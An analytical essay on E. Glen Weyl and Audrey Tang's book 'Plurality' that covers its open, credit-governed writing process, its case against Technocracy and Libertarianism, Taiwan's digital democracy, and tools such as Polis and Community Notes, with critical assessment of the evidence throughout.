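# "⿻ Plurality" by E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang: its structure, arguments, proposed technologies and view of AI

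## What the book is, how it was written and what ⿻ means

*⿻ 數位 Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* is a 2024 book about digital technology that helps people work together across their differences. Its authors are the American economist E. Glen Weyl, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang, and several dozen volunteers credited together as the "⿻ Community". They oppose two rival visions of the future, one in which AI and experts run society and share out the proceeds, and another in which markets and cryptography replace politics. They wrote the book in public, gave up their copyright, and set out to manage the writing with the same voting and funding methods that the book recommends. They offer the book as a demonstration of its own ideas, so the way they produced it is also a small piece of evidence about those ideas.

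### Authors, editions and licence

When the book appeared, Weyl led the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a Microsoft Research project. He had also founded RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new voting and funding rules, and had co-written *Radical Markets* with Eric Posner. Tang was Taiwan's first Minister of Digital Affairs and left the post in the month of publication. By the time Caroline Green interviewed Tang for *AI and Democracy* (2025), a University of Oxford podcast episode, Tang had become Taiwan's cyber ambassador at large. In *About the Authors*, Weyl and Tang credit the other contributors with "most of the total work". *Plurality*'s credits name 14 people under editing, nine under translation and seven under technical work, among other roles. The editors include Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

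RadicalxChange published the book, and its launch notice, *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024), is dated 20 May 2024. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists a 586-page hardback with the same date. On the book's website, Weyl and Tang also offer the text free as web pages, a PDF and an ePub, and report volunteer translations into more than a dozen languages. English and Traditional Mandarin are the two root versions. Translators into other languages work in "forks", separate copies of the project that each group runs itself. The Japanese group was among the most active. Its leader, Nishio, counted 44 participants in *Plurality in Japan*, and the book became a best-seller in Japan, according to Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* page.

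The licence is Creative Commons Zero, or CC0, by which authors give up their copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may copy, translate, rewrite or sell the text, with or without naming its authors. The maintainers' only remaining control is over which offshoots they recognise, and in *Plurality*'s *About the project* they plan to link only to those that match the original in content, values and management style. Publishers had trouble working with these terms. According to Nishio's notes, *サイボウズ式ブックス出版協力* ("publishing cooperation with Cybozu Style Books"), the Japanese publisher asked for a signed contract before it would help, although the text needed no permission. Weyl was glad to sign, and mentioned that the Mandarin publisher had drawn up its own contract as a transfer of copyright, which was also unnecessary. Neither Weyl nor Tang takes royalties, a promise they tied to the legal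 duties of their posts on an earlier *Plurality* site.

Because the text is open, it keeps changing. *Finding Your Dao*, *Plurality*'s guide for readers, calls the book a "living document" and warns that any printed copy is almost certainly out of date. Chapter 5-4 of the online text now covers events of late 2024, months after the first printing. A citation therefore has to name the chapter, and preferably the date of reading, because page numbers apply only to the printed edition.

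### How the community wrote it

The authors kept the text in Git, a system programmers use to record every change to a set of files and who made it, and put it on the website GitHub, where anyone could read it. Readers could report a problem by opening an "issue", a public note describing a task, or propose an edit by submitting a "pull request", which others could inspect line by line before a maintainer merged it into the main text. Tang and Weyl were the first maintainers.

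In *Pull requests*, a page of instructions for contributors, *Plurality*'s maintainers asked for anything from copyedits to whole blocks of argument, and welcomed contributions drafted with AI models. They aimed to keep one coherent authorial voice rather than produce an anthology.

Nishio's *Diary 2024-04-13* (2024) describes pull request 884, which added the book's index in the last weeks before publication. Nishio had extracted most of the entries with a script and added by hand the 50 to 80 keywords it missed. Then Weyl and Nishio edited the same file at once, and Git reported a conflict, a routine problem in open-source work. They trusted each other and could settle it by talking. Nishio suggested moving Weyl's changes into another file, and merged most of them with a script.

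### The Plural Management protocol

Weyl and Tang wanted more than ordinary open-source labour. On most GitHub projects, a few maintainers decide which changes to accept, and everyone else can only propose them. *Plural Management* (2024), by South, Erichsen, Jain and colleagues including Weyl, describes an alternative in which contributors earn a say by contributing. The book project's documentation sets out a working procedure based on the paper.

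The whole project depends on a community currency, the plural credit. People earn credits by working on the book and cannot sell them or give them away. *Plurality*'s maintainers list three uses in *Plural Credits*: public recognition, a vote in the project's decisions, and small benefits such as a plurality.net email address.

Members first use credits to rank the open issues. They put credits behind the ones they want solved, and a matching fund adds more under quadratic funding, which favours an issue with many small backers over one with a single large backer. Under *Plurality*'s *Plural Management Protocol*, the matching credits would most likely come from the largest holders, "such as E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang". Whoever submits an accepted edit that addresses an issue earns a bounty in proportion to the issue's priority, less a small tax that pays for reviewing.

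Members decide on the edit itself by quadratic voting. Casting v votes uses kv² credits, where k is a constant set for each pull request. The edit is accepted if votes in favour outnumber votes against after a one-week review period.

On top of the vote sits a bet. Each voter pays a further |v| credits and gets back 2|v| if the decision goes the way they voted. Take a voter who cares only about credits and thinks an edit has a probability p of acceptance. Casting v votes in favour brings an expected gain of

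v(2p − 1) − kv²,

which is largest at v = (p − ½)/k. (The documentation has half that amount, |p − ½|/2k, which does not follow from the payments it lays down.) If k is 0.1 and the voter gives the edit an 80% chance, the best choice is three votes, for an expected profit of 0.9 credits. If p is below one half, the same reasoning favours votes against.

The designers included the bet because reviewing is dull. Members with few credits can earn more by sifting submissions for members who have many credits and little time. But someone who likes an edit and expects others to reject it stands to earn credits by voting against it, so the tally mixes opinions about the text with guesses about how others will vote. In a young project where two people hold the most credits, much of that guessing would be about those two.

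The software that keeps the accounts was first called Gov4Git and later renamed GitRules. It stores the ledger of credits in Git, and members keep copies of the ledger for the same reason they keep copies of the text. Unlike most blockchains, GitRules doesn't pay anyone to maintain the ledger.

### How far the community governed the book

*Collaborative Technology and Democracy* (chapter 5-0) describes this system partly as history and partly as a plan. It reports that contributors ranked the work together, received recognition in the community currency, used that currency in voting and ranking, and settled contentious issues with the book's deliberation tools. It adds that the community "will" approve changes to the text through advanced voting and prediction markets. Microsoft Research goes further and calls *⿻ Plurality* the world's first "fully open-source, democratically governed book".

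The dates do not support the stronger description, at least for the printed edition. Weyl and Tang announced the project in September 2022 with Protocol Labs, a software company that offered to build the governance tool. *Gov4git*, published by Weyl, Sitkiewicz and Maymounkov in March 2023, announced that the book would be the tool's pilot and deferred voting on changes to later releases. According to Gov4Git Foundation posts collected with *Waimea* (2024), the tool was first previewed publicly and deployed to the book's community in February 2024. That was three months before publication, when most of the very long book was presumably in draft. On 4 March the *Plurality* project's wiki still introduced the protocol as something "we plan to implement".

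The maintainers had decided that community input would be advisory until the book was in print, so Weyl and Tang had the final say over the whole first edition. They planned to hand over full control afterwards, and the *Plurality* documentation's welcome page still describes this as a plan. The software does not require maintainers to give up control. In March 2024 the Gov4Git Foundation released a second mechanism, Waimea, in which a stake of P credits moves an edit's score by √P and the losing side's stakes go to the winning side. Maintainers can still accept or reject an edit "regardless of the popular vote", and can issue or destroy credits, provided they do so openly.

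Newcomers also started with no credits and had to earn some before they could take a real part. Japanese contributors who shared notes on installing the tool, *gov4gitのインストール方法*, thought it a high hurdle for anyone unused to Git. One wondered what joining would let a person do.

GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so people had opened at least 884 of them by mid-April 2024, and at least 1,127 by the time somebody proposed a later edit to *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*. These figures count only proposals, and Weyl and Tang don't say in chapter 5-0 how many votes members cast or how many edits were decided by vote. The book is good evidence that dozens of people can write a long text in the open under two lead authors, as many software projects had already suggested, but the trial of government by credits and quadratic votes had barely begun when the book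 went to print.

### What ⿻ means

Weyl and Tang briefly define ⿻ as "technology for collaboration across social difference" in chapter 3-0 of *Plurality*, *What is ⿻?*. The symbol comes from Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, and was originally meant to describe how the parts of a Chinese character fit together, in this case with one part laid over another. Weyl and Tang chose it because it shows overlapping squares. The noun is usually read aloud as "Plurality". The adjective can be read as "digital", "plural", "shuwei", "overlapping" or another word that suits the sentence, such as "collaborative" or "networked".

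The fuller definition combines a claim about what society is like, a claim about what makes it flourish and a programme for engineers. Weyl and Tang associate each part with a thinker.

The description comes from Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who wrote *The Human Condition* (1958). She held that "men, not Man, live on the earth", and made this plurality the basic condition of political life. Weyl and Tang take from it a picture of society as a fabric of groups that cross one another. A nurse in Taipei may also be a Catholic, a union member and a chess player, and each group connects her with people who differ from her in other ways. On this account, the overlaps make both her and the groups what they are. Weyl and Tang contrast this with "monist atomism", the view that society consists only of individuals and one social whole, which they attribute to both rival visions.

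The normative part comes from Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, whose ideal is a "connected society" in which people often form ties across lines of difference. Weyl and Tang recast this ideal as a metaphor about energy. Diversity is a fuel that can explode into conflict, and societies succeed largely to the extent that they harness it for growth. They accept in chapter 5-0 that this fuel can run out, because people who bridge their differences often wear them away, so a ⿻ society has to keep producing new ones. As evidence, they cite the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, who used populations' migratory distance from Africa to study how diversity relates to long-run development. That work gives the metaphor only partial support, because Ashraf and Galor's 2013 paper found a hump-shaped relation, in which both very low and very high diversity went with poorer development.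 Weyl and Tang could answer that very diverse societies merely lacked good ways to harness their diversity, but they would need to show that this was the reason.

Tang proposes using digital technology to build those engines, much as industrial engineers learned to burn oil safely. Tang has called this agenda "Plurality" since 2016. Its emblem is the Mandarin word 數位 (*shuwei*), which appears in Tang's ministerial title and in Taiwan means "digital", or "several" when it refers to people. The book's preface, *Seeing Plural*, turns this double meaning into a principle: "To be plural is to be digital." The pun makes a good name, but it is a coincidence of vocabulary and gives no reason to expect computers to promote pluralism.

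A reader can accept one of the three parts without accepting the others. They may agree with Arendt that people belong to many overlapping groups and still doubt that diversity drives growth, or share Allen's ideal but think that schools and unions serve it better than software does. The rest of the book has to justify the last step, from the ideal to the technology.

### The seven parts

Chapter numbers combine part and chapter, so that 5-4 belongs to Part 5. The project's chapter summaries, *Plurality*'s *Description and Summaries*, set out the argument in this order:

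1. Preface: a short call to reclaim technology from authoritarianism for the sake of freedom and democracy.
2. Introduction (2-0 to 2-2): the problem and the main example. Technology and democracy are at odds in the West, while Taiwan serves as the case in which they are allies.
3. Plurality (3-0 to 3-3): the philosophy, with its roots in natural and social science, and a history of the internet as an early ⿻ project that lost its way.
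4. Freedom (4-0 to 4-5): the foundations. Human rights are the "operating system" of a democracy, and open protocols for identity, association, commerce, contract and access should extend them online.
5. Democracy (5-0 to 5-7): the tools for collaboration, from brain-to-brain communication between a few people, through deliberation and voting, to markets that span the world.
6. Impact (6-0 to 6-4): the uses outside government, in the workplace, health, media and the environment.
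7. Forward (7-0 and 7-1): the route from here. Taxes on digital services would pay for shared infrastructure that civil society develops, and readers in every sector get something to do.

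## The case against Technocracy and Libertarianism, and the example of Taiwan

Weyl and Tang open their argument in Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* (chapter 2-0) with a conflict. Technology and democracy have become enemies, they write, and could have been allies. They get there in four steps:

1. Digital technology threatens democracy from two opposite sides.
2. Democracies respond with hostility, and invest less in technology of their own.
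3. Societies can choose the direction of technology, largely through what they invest in.
4. Two ideologies, Technocracy and Libertarianism, have steered that choice for about half a century.

If all four hold, a democracy can improve its position by backing a different vision. Weyl and Tang propose ⿻ as that vision and present Taiwan as the place that has gone furthest in trying it.

### Two threats and a hostile reply

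The "antisocial" threat comes from technologies that pull people apart, chiefly social media and cryptocurrency. Weyl and Tang associate these with loneliness, insecure work, polarization, unregulated speculation and a weaker ability to act together against dangers such as climate change. The "centralizing" threat comes from machine learning and mass data collection, which let a few companies, engineers or officials watch everyone else and set the rules they live by. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson place free societies in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarianism, and Weyl and Tang argue that technology is squeezing this corridor from both sides.

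Weyl and Tang say early on that they will accept critics' grievances "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". This is diplomatic, but they then use the grievances as premises. For example, they write that social media "may well have contributed" to the rise in polarization since 2000. Their note to that sentence lists, without comment, a paper in which Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. Another note reports a Pew survey in which a median of 57% of people across the countries polled thought social media had been good for their democracy, and 35% thought it had been bad. The United States was the outlier, with 64% saying it had been bad. The antisocial threat may be partly an American worry that Weyl and Tang have generalised.

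Weyl and Tang argue that democracies have been hostile to technology in return. Public opinion turned against large technology companies in the late 2010s. Most rich democracies let public research spending fall as a share of GDP while businesses and the Chinese state spent more. OpenAI's founders said they sought government money first and turned to private investors only after repeated refusals. Weyl and Tang also point out that the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia ranked above Canada and Italy in the UN's 2022 index of digital government. The spending trend is good evidence, but the comparison with autocracies is selective, because the democracies Denmark, Finland and South Korea led the same index.

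Weyl and Tang use the recent past to argue that technology could have taken another path. Writers in the 1980s heralded AI as the coming revolution, but the decade's defining machine was the personal computer, which helped people do their own work. In the 1990s, novelists imagined escapist virtual worlds while the internet connected real people. Weyl and Tang trace today's heavy private investment in AI and crypto to earlier decisions by public research funders. Money and policy surely affect which inventions arrive first, but AI may have fallen behind the personal computer in the 1980s because the computers of the time were too slow for it, not because anyone chose a different path.

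### Two rivals from a computer game

The ideologies' names come from *Civilization VI: Gathering Storm*, a strategy game in which players guide a people from prehistory into the future. Late in the game, players can choose Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism or Digital Democracy. Weyl and Tang think these options describe this century's great political argument as accurately as communism, fascism and democracy described the last century's. ⿻ is their version of Digital Democracy.

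Technocrats promise abundance. In the essay "Moore's Law for Everything", OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would make material goods cheap enough to end scarcity, at least in principle. Because the owners of the machines might keep the gains, Technocrats usually want to share those gains through a universal basic income. Many also favour strong central limits on who can use the machines, which might otherwise escape human control. Weyl and Tang name Altman, the investor Reid Hoffman and, until recently, Elon Musk as leading exponents. Their leading examples from China are Jack Ma and the government's AI development plan. The Technocratic canon includes the fiction of Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks and the futurism of Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. Weyl and Tang call Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) perhaps the purest expression of the view.

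Followers of Libertarianism expect cryptography and networks to replace politics, so that individuals can trade freely beyond the reach of any government. They favour private digital currencies, immersive virtual worlds, strong encryption and "seasteads", floating cities outside national territory. Their canon includes Ayn Rand's novels, *The Sovereign Individual* by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State* and the blog of Curtis Yarvin. They also treat Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* as a blueprint, though it was apparently meant as a warning. Weyl and Tang see the investor Peter Thiel as the central figure, since he has funded or promoted several of the others.

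### Monist atomism and Simmel's alternative

Weyl and Tang argue that Technocracy and Libertarianism share a mistake, which *Living in a ⿻ World* (chapter 3-1 of Plurality) calls "monist atomism". The term joins two ideas that Weyl had already opposed to pluralism in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, a 2022 essay for RadicalxChange. Weyl and Tang trace the mistake to an outdated view of science, in which one set of universal laws governs one kind of basic particle. In society, the particles are individuals and the state or the market supplies the laws. Technocrats put society as a whole first, and imagine a single rational planner whose answers rise above social divisions. Libertarians put the individual first, who deals with other people as a customer and leaves when dissatisfied. Weyl and Tang say that both views overlook the groups between the individual and society as a whole.

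Much of chapter 3-1 describes how simple reduction to parts kept failing in twentieth-century science, from Gödel's theorem to ecology. Weyl and Tang rightly warn against taking the analogies too literally, since Gödel's theorem, for example, has no bearing on whether a national AI planner would work.

*Plurality* makes better use of Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote about the "intersection of social circles" in 1908. Its chapter *Connected Society* (3-2) argues that people in an isolated village spend their lives in one circle of kin, which largely defines them. In a city, people work with one group, worship with another and campaign with a third. The more groups a person joins, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones. Twenty groups allow about a million combinations of memberships. City dwellers therefore feel unique, and sometimes misunderstood,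 because they share only part of themselves with each person around them.

Libertarians start with individuals, who then form groups, whereas Simmel thought that individuality comes from the overlap of the groups a person belongs to. The individual is also "dividual", because each person is divided among many loyalties. If Simmel was right, then identity papers, property rights and voting rules that treat people as interchangeable units leave out much of what makes them who they are. *Intersectional individuality* (2016), a study of Simmel's chapter, adds that he saw increasingly complex intersections as a sign of advancing civilization. Weyl and Tang share some of that optimism. But even if individuality comes from overlapping groups, it doesn't follow that more overlap is always better, or that a government can measure it.

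### Did the two ideologies cause stagnation?

Weyl and Tang also make an economic criticism, which is easier to test. US total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew about twice as fast from the 1920s to the 1970s as it did before or after. Since then, only the top 1% of Americans have had income growth above the average for the earlier period. Weyl and Tang blame automation, which they link to Technocracy, and faith in free markets, which they link to Libertarianism.

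Weyl and Tang's main evidence on automation is a 2019 paper by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. They estimated that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut the demand for labour in the United States by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. These figures measure effects on the demand for labour, though Weyl and Tang describe them as changes in productivity. The figures help explain why workers' share of income fell, but are less useful for explaining why growth slowed.

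They also don't show that an ideology was responsible. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both effects mainly from changes in labour's share of income within industries, and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Firms might have automated because of tax rules, wages or what engineers found easy. Weyl and Tang take their data on the slowdown from Robert Gordon, who thinks it happened because inventions as useful as electricity and indoor plumbing come only once.

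The timing also fits their argument poorly. The slowdown began in the early 1970s, long before Bitcoin or modern AI. US productivity growth revived from about 1995 to 2004, even though Weyl and Tang say Libertarianism was "arguably at its peak in the 1990s". They also concede that the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone fit neither ideology. Since these were the period's defining technologies, it is hard to see how Technocracy could have dominated its technology. They might reply that these were welcome exceptions in a half-century of automation, but they would have to show that Technocrats drove that automation more than ordinary cost-cutting did. They present almost no evidence on free-market policy and refer readers to other books, including Weyl's own *Radical Markets*.

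Newer research on AI supports the worry about displacement more than the claim about stagnation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The losses came mainly where AI automates tasks rather than helping people with them. The study measured employment, not output, so it doesn't show whether AI will speed up growth. If it does, Weyl and Tang will need to base their case against Technocracy on who controls the gains rather than on stagnation.

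### Who belongs in which camp

Weyl and Tang admit in chapter 3-1 that the two rivals "can be seen as ideological caricatures", and some of the groupings are strange. The Technocrats include both Bostrom, who became known for warning that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, and Altman, who runs a company trying to build them. They also include a Chinese state plan and a Californian proposal for cash payments, which have little in common except AI and a central authority. Among the Libertarians, Yarvin wants a ruler with the powers of a chief executive, which sounds more like central command than freedom from it. Weyl and Tang could answer that Yarvin's rulers would compete for residents as companies compete for customers, and that the word "Corporate" covers this. But J. D. Vance, whom they list as a Thiel protégé, became vice-president of the United States in 2025. That fits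 poorly with the aim of dissolving the nation-state, although they allow that some Libertarians see nationalists as temporary allies.

Srinivasan divides the same world differently, into three poles: the *New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024) compares this with Weyl's scheme. Vitalik Buterin, a friendly critic who contributed to the book, explains its difference from libertarianism more clearly than Weyl and Tang do. Srinivasan wants people to found new communities that have room to grow away from existing states. Tang prefers to "fork and merge", which means building a better version of a public service outside government and then persuading the government to adopt it. Buterin uses synthetic meat as an example. Srinivasan would ask how its fans and its opponents can each have their own city, while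 Weyl and Tang would ask how both can live freely in one society and still cooperate on everything else.

Libertarians have a good reply to the charge of atomism. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defended a minimal state partly so that people could form whatever communities they liked. Buterin also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who presents libertarianism as "deep multiculturalism", a way for groups with very different values to share a government without sharing a culture. Neither of them reduces society to isolated individuals and a whole. Buterin still sees two differences between libertarianism and Plurality. Weyl and Tang want institutions that actively bring groups together, while libertarians are content to let them coexist. They also want each person to belong to several groups at once, whereas moving to a like-minded city tends to put all of a person's loyalties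 in one place. The disagreement is therefore about how much institutions should do to connect groups, which the term "monist atomism" describes poorly.

Weyl has also addressed the objection that his view is vague. On the P2P Foundation website, he concedes that the thinking behind plural institutions is "far from converging" on one best design. Buterin has a related doubt, because ⿻ sometimes seems to him an "umbrella" over ideas that people could accept or reject separately.

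The three-way scheme also leaves little room for ordinary democracy with better regulation. Weyl and Tang mention "stagnant" democracy as something to avoid, and they treat Europe's privacy and competition laws mainly as signs of hostility, though they accept that such laws could be part of a positive programme. Many readers who dislike both Technocracy and Libertarianism will prefer better-regulated democracy, and chapter 2-0 gives them little reason not to.

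### The parliament occupation and g0v

*Plurality* uses Taiwan to show that technology and democracy can help each other in practice. The chapter *A View from Yushan* (2-1) begins on 18 March 2014, when students climbed the fence of Taiwan's legislature to protest against a trade agreement with China. They stayed for over three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. Hundreds of people from g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a network of volunteer programmers and activists founded in 2012, helped to broadcast and document the occupation. On 30 March half a million people marched in support. A week later the legislature's speaker accepted the demand for a review procedure before the agreement could pass. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister, then recruited Tang as a young "reverse mentor", and Tang joined the cabinet in 2016.

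Weyl and Tang contrast this with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, which lasted hours and left the country more divided. But they leave out the worst night of the protests, 23 March, when some protesters tried to extend the occupation to the Executive Yuan, the seat of the cabinet. According to New Politics' *Beyond Fear and Complacency*, police evicted them brutally and seriously injured dozens of people, including journalists and doctors. An opinion writer in the Taipei Times (2024), who was a school student during the protests, still recalled the shock ten years later but credited the movement with drawing young people into politics.

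Participants also give reasons for the wide support that have little to do with software. In New Bloom's *Savungaz Valincinan* (2016), an activist recalls that China's influence upset people most, but organisers stressed the government's improper procedure because talk of national identity would have split their supporters. In New Bloom's *Wei Yang* (2019), another activist says China had been a "concrete external enemy" for the student movement since 2012. A common adversary and a careful choice of message could have produced much of the consensus without any livestream.

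### vTaiwan, Uber and the power to say no

After the occupation, g0v volunteers created vTaiwan to apply similar methods to new laws. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* (chapter 2-2) describes a process with four stages, which are proposal, opinion collection, deliberation and legislation. Volunteers collected opinions with Polis, which maps opinion groups and the statements they agree on.

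vTaiwan's best-known case began in 2015, when it asked the public how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Participants first split into camps for and against Uber, then agreed on matters such as insurance and fair rules for all drivers. The consultation helped shape the transport ministry's rules the following year, which created a new category of taxi that passengers could book by app. But fines and bargaining determined what Uber itself did. It left Taiwan in February 2017, after the government sharply raised its fines, and came back two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies.

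Weyl and Tang report that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, and that 80% of them led to legislative action. They don't list the issues or define "legislative action", which could mean anything from a minor amendment to a new law that followed the participants' wishes. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Vorreiter digitaler Bürgerbeteiligung* explains that citizens brought proposals to weekly meetings, where government representatives could accept or reject them. Officials had therefore already shown interest in the issues that went forward, so a high success rate among those issues is much less surprising. vTaiwan never bound the government, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* notes that the government could refuse to discuss an issue there at all.

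At its peak vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, or 1% of the population, but participation later fell. Weyl and Tang now list the pandemic first among the causes, because it stopped face-to-face meetings, followed by the heavy volunteer work, the narrow range of topics and the government's lack of any duty to respond. An earlier draft of the chapter, which members of g0v (2024) quoted in their chat archive that March, attributed "a relative decline of the platform recently" to only the last three causes.

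The government's own platform, Join, has lasted better than vTaiwan, and Weyl and Tang say that about half the population has used it. Officials must respond to any proposal with enough support, but they don't have to agree to it. The German edition of Bertelsmann Stiftung's assessment lists a lack of deliberation among the limits of the two platforms. Join reached so many people partly because it required less of its users than vTaiwan did.

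### The pandemic, and what one country can prove

Weyl and Tang's most impressive figures come from the pandemic. By April 2021 Taiwan had recorded 12 deaths from Covid-19 without imposing a lockdown, and in 2020 its economy grew faster than that of any rich country except Ireland. Volunteers had used open government data to build a map of pharmacies with masks in stock, and g0v members had helped officials design contact tracing that protected privacy. Weyl and Tang acknowledge that Taiwan benefited from being an island, from early travel restrictions and from having an epidemiologist as vice-president. The government also banned mask exports and rationed masks through its national health insurance system, both centralized measures that a Technocrat would approve of. Weyl and Tang admit that results worsened from mid-2021, when vaccines mattered most and Taiwan was short of them. They suggest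 that Taiwan may draw its unusual cohesion from crises and may still have to find a way to sustain it.

Weyl and Tang then compare Taiwan with other democracies on growth, inequality, crime, loneliness and trust. Most of the numbers are good, but they mainly describe Taiwan at one point in time, and showing that digital democracy had an effect requires evidence of change. The traditional measure of income inequality stayed flat over the decade. Political polarization was low by international standards, but some studies found that it had risen slightly since the Sunflower Movement, as the new tools spread. In 2025 campaigners forced recall votes against 31 opposition legislators, and voters rejected all of the recalls. Electronics exports are an obvious cause of Taiwan's growth, and many of the chips it sells go into the AI systems that Weyl and Tang associate with Technocracy.

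Weyl and Tang acknowledge that tracing cause and effect is beyond the scope of the chapter. Taiwan's record is still a counterexample to the view that digital technology must corrode a democracy. It also shows that a government can invite critics in, publish its data and use the critics' work without losing control. It cannot show how much the tools contributed, because Taiwan also had a new government, a strong protest culture and a permanent threat from China when it adopted them. A fairer test would compare disputes that went through vTaiwan with similar ones that ministries handled in the usual way.

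Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digital Democracy* (2021) concluded that no other country could directly transfer Taiwan's mixture of conditions. It treats fast internet access for everyone as a precondition. Countries can buy that, but trust in the authorities and a lively protest culture are harder to reproduce. When asked what Taiwan could offer the rest of the world, Tang replied that it had "no perfect offering".

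## The technologies the book proposes and how they work

Taiwan tried only a few of the tools in *Plurality*. In chapter 5-0, Weyl and Tang arrange the whole set along one scale, which trades depth of collaboration against breadth.

### Depth against breadth

Weyl and Tang want all of these technologies to increase supermodularity, the property that a group working together produces more than its members would separately. Suppose three people make goods worth 10 each when they work alone, a total of 25 when any two work together, and 45 when all three do. Collaboration gains the three of them 15. But each person adds 20 to what the other two could make, so paying everyone the value they add would cost 60, and the group has only 45. Competitive markets tend to pay people what they add, so Weyl and Tang argue in *Social Markets* (chapter 5-7 of *Plurality*) that markets underfund this kind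 of work.

The depth of a collaboration is roughly how much supermodularity a given group achieves, by its members' own standards. Breadth is the social distance that the collaboration crosses. A large family in one village may find deep collaboration easier than five strangers on different continents. Economists draw such a trade-off as a frontier, a curve showing the most of one good thing that people can have for each amount of another. Weyl and Tang mark seven points on theirs and hope to push the whole curve outward. In the order of *Plurality*'s chapter summaries, from deepest to broadest, they are:

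1. Post-symbolic communication: sharing experience directly between brains. This is speculative, and Weyl and Tang themselves call it "wildly futuristic".
2. Immersive shared reality: sharing sights, sounds and other sensations at a distance. Virtual-reality headsets exist, but convincing touch and smell are still experimental.
3. Creative collaboration: making art, science or software together. Shared documents and Git already do this.
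4. Augmented deliberation: discussion among very large groups. Polis and Community Notes are working examples.
5. Adaptive administration: translating between legal and administrative systems, so that people can live in different ways under the rule of law. Language translation exists, but the legal part is mostly a proposal.
6. ⿻ voting: letting voters express how much they care. Quadratic voting is in use, while the more elaborate versions are designs on paper.
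7. Social markets: paying for shared goods across large populations. Quadratic funding is in use on a small scale.

Weyl and Tang use bandwidth as a rough guide to depth, and the number of participants only as shorthand for breadth. The frontier helps readers picture the tradeoff between depth and breadth, but nobody could use it to measure whether a tool had improved that tradeoff.

### Identity from overlapping relationships

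Voting and funding tools count people, so they need a way to detect when one person holds several accounts. In the "Identity and Personhood" chapter (4-1) of *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang warn that without one, whoever can produce the most false credentials will capture any vote.

India's Aadhaar system solves the problem with biometrics. It holds a photograph, two iris scans and ten fingerprints for each resident, and has enrolled more than 99% of the population. When someone claims a service, a device sends a fingerprint to the central database and gets back a yes or a no. The administrators can therefore link one person's activities across many services. Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded in 2019, also scans irises, but stores only a scrambled code that shows whether the same eye has enrolled before. It uses the scan only to open an account, which protects privacy but lets the owner sell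 the account or a thief take it. If printers and AI can someday fake an iris, the whole system could fail at once.

Weyl and Tang would verify identity through the people and institutions that already know a person. A woman who has to prove her age could ask her school, her doctor and some old friends to vouch for it. They know her age from ordinary contact, so nobody has to monitor her. A forger would have to corrupt several unrelated sources. If she lost her digital key, any three of five friends or institutions she had chosen could restore it.

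Strangers are a harder case because they may know nobody in common, so Weyl and Tang propose linking them through chains of trust. If everyone had 100 contacts and no circles overlapped, five steps would reach 100⁵, or ten billion people. Real circles overlap, so the usual distance is about six steps. But trust weakens along a chain. If each link holds 90% of the time, a chain of six holds only 53% of the time, and three independent chains are needed for about a 90% chance that at least one holds. The chains are also vulnerable to fake accounts that vouch for one another.

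The chapter opens with a fictional refugee, Mulu, whose asylum claim succeeds partly because 76 trusted sources praise the schools she built. A refugee whose friends had died or lost touch would have far less evidence to offer. One advantage of biometrics is that a fingerprint reader would work equally well for both women.

### Bridging: Polis and Community Notes

Bridging systems look for support from people who usually disagree, whereas social media feeds often show people more of what similar users liked. Weyl and Tang describe the two main examples of bridging systems in chapter 5-4 of *Plurality*, "Augmented Deliberation".

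In Polis, participants vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses the table into a map on which people who voted alike appear close together, then divides the map into opinion groups. To find common ground, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19. A statement with 60% support in both scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even if the first group is so large that the other statement has more total support.

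Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, works without separate groups. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method when the site was still Twitter and they worked there. Their model predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. The software infers this scale from the ratings, and in practice it runs roughly from the political left to the right. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The software picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values that is five times heavier for μ and the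 i terms than for the f terms. It therefore explains the ratings by shared viewpoint as far as it can, and iₙ reflects only what is left over. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if iₙ reached 0.40.

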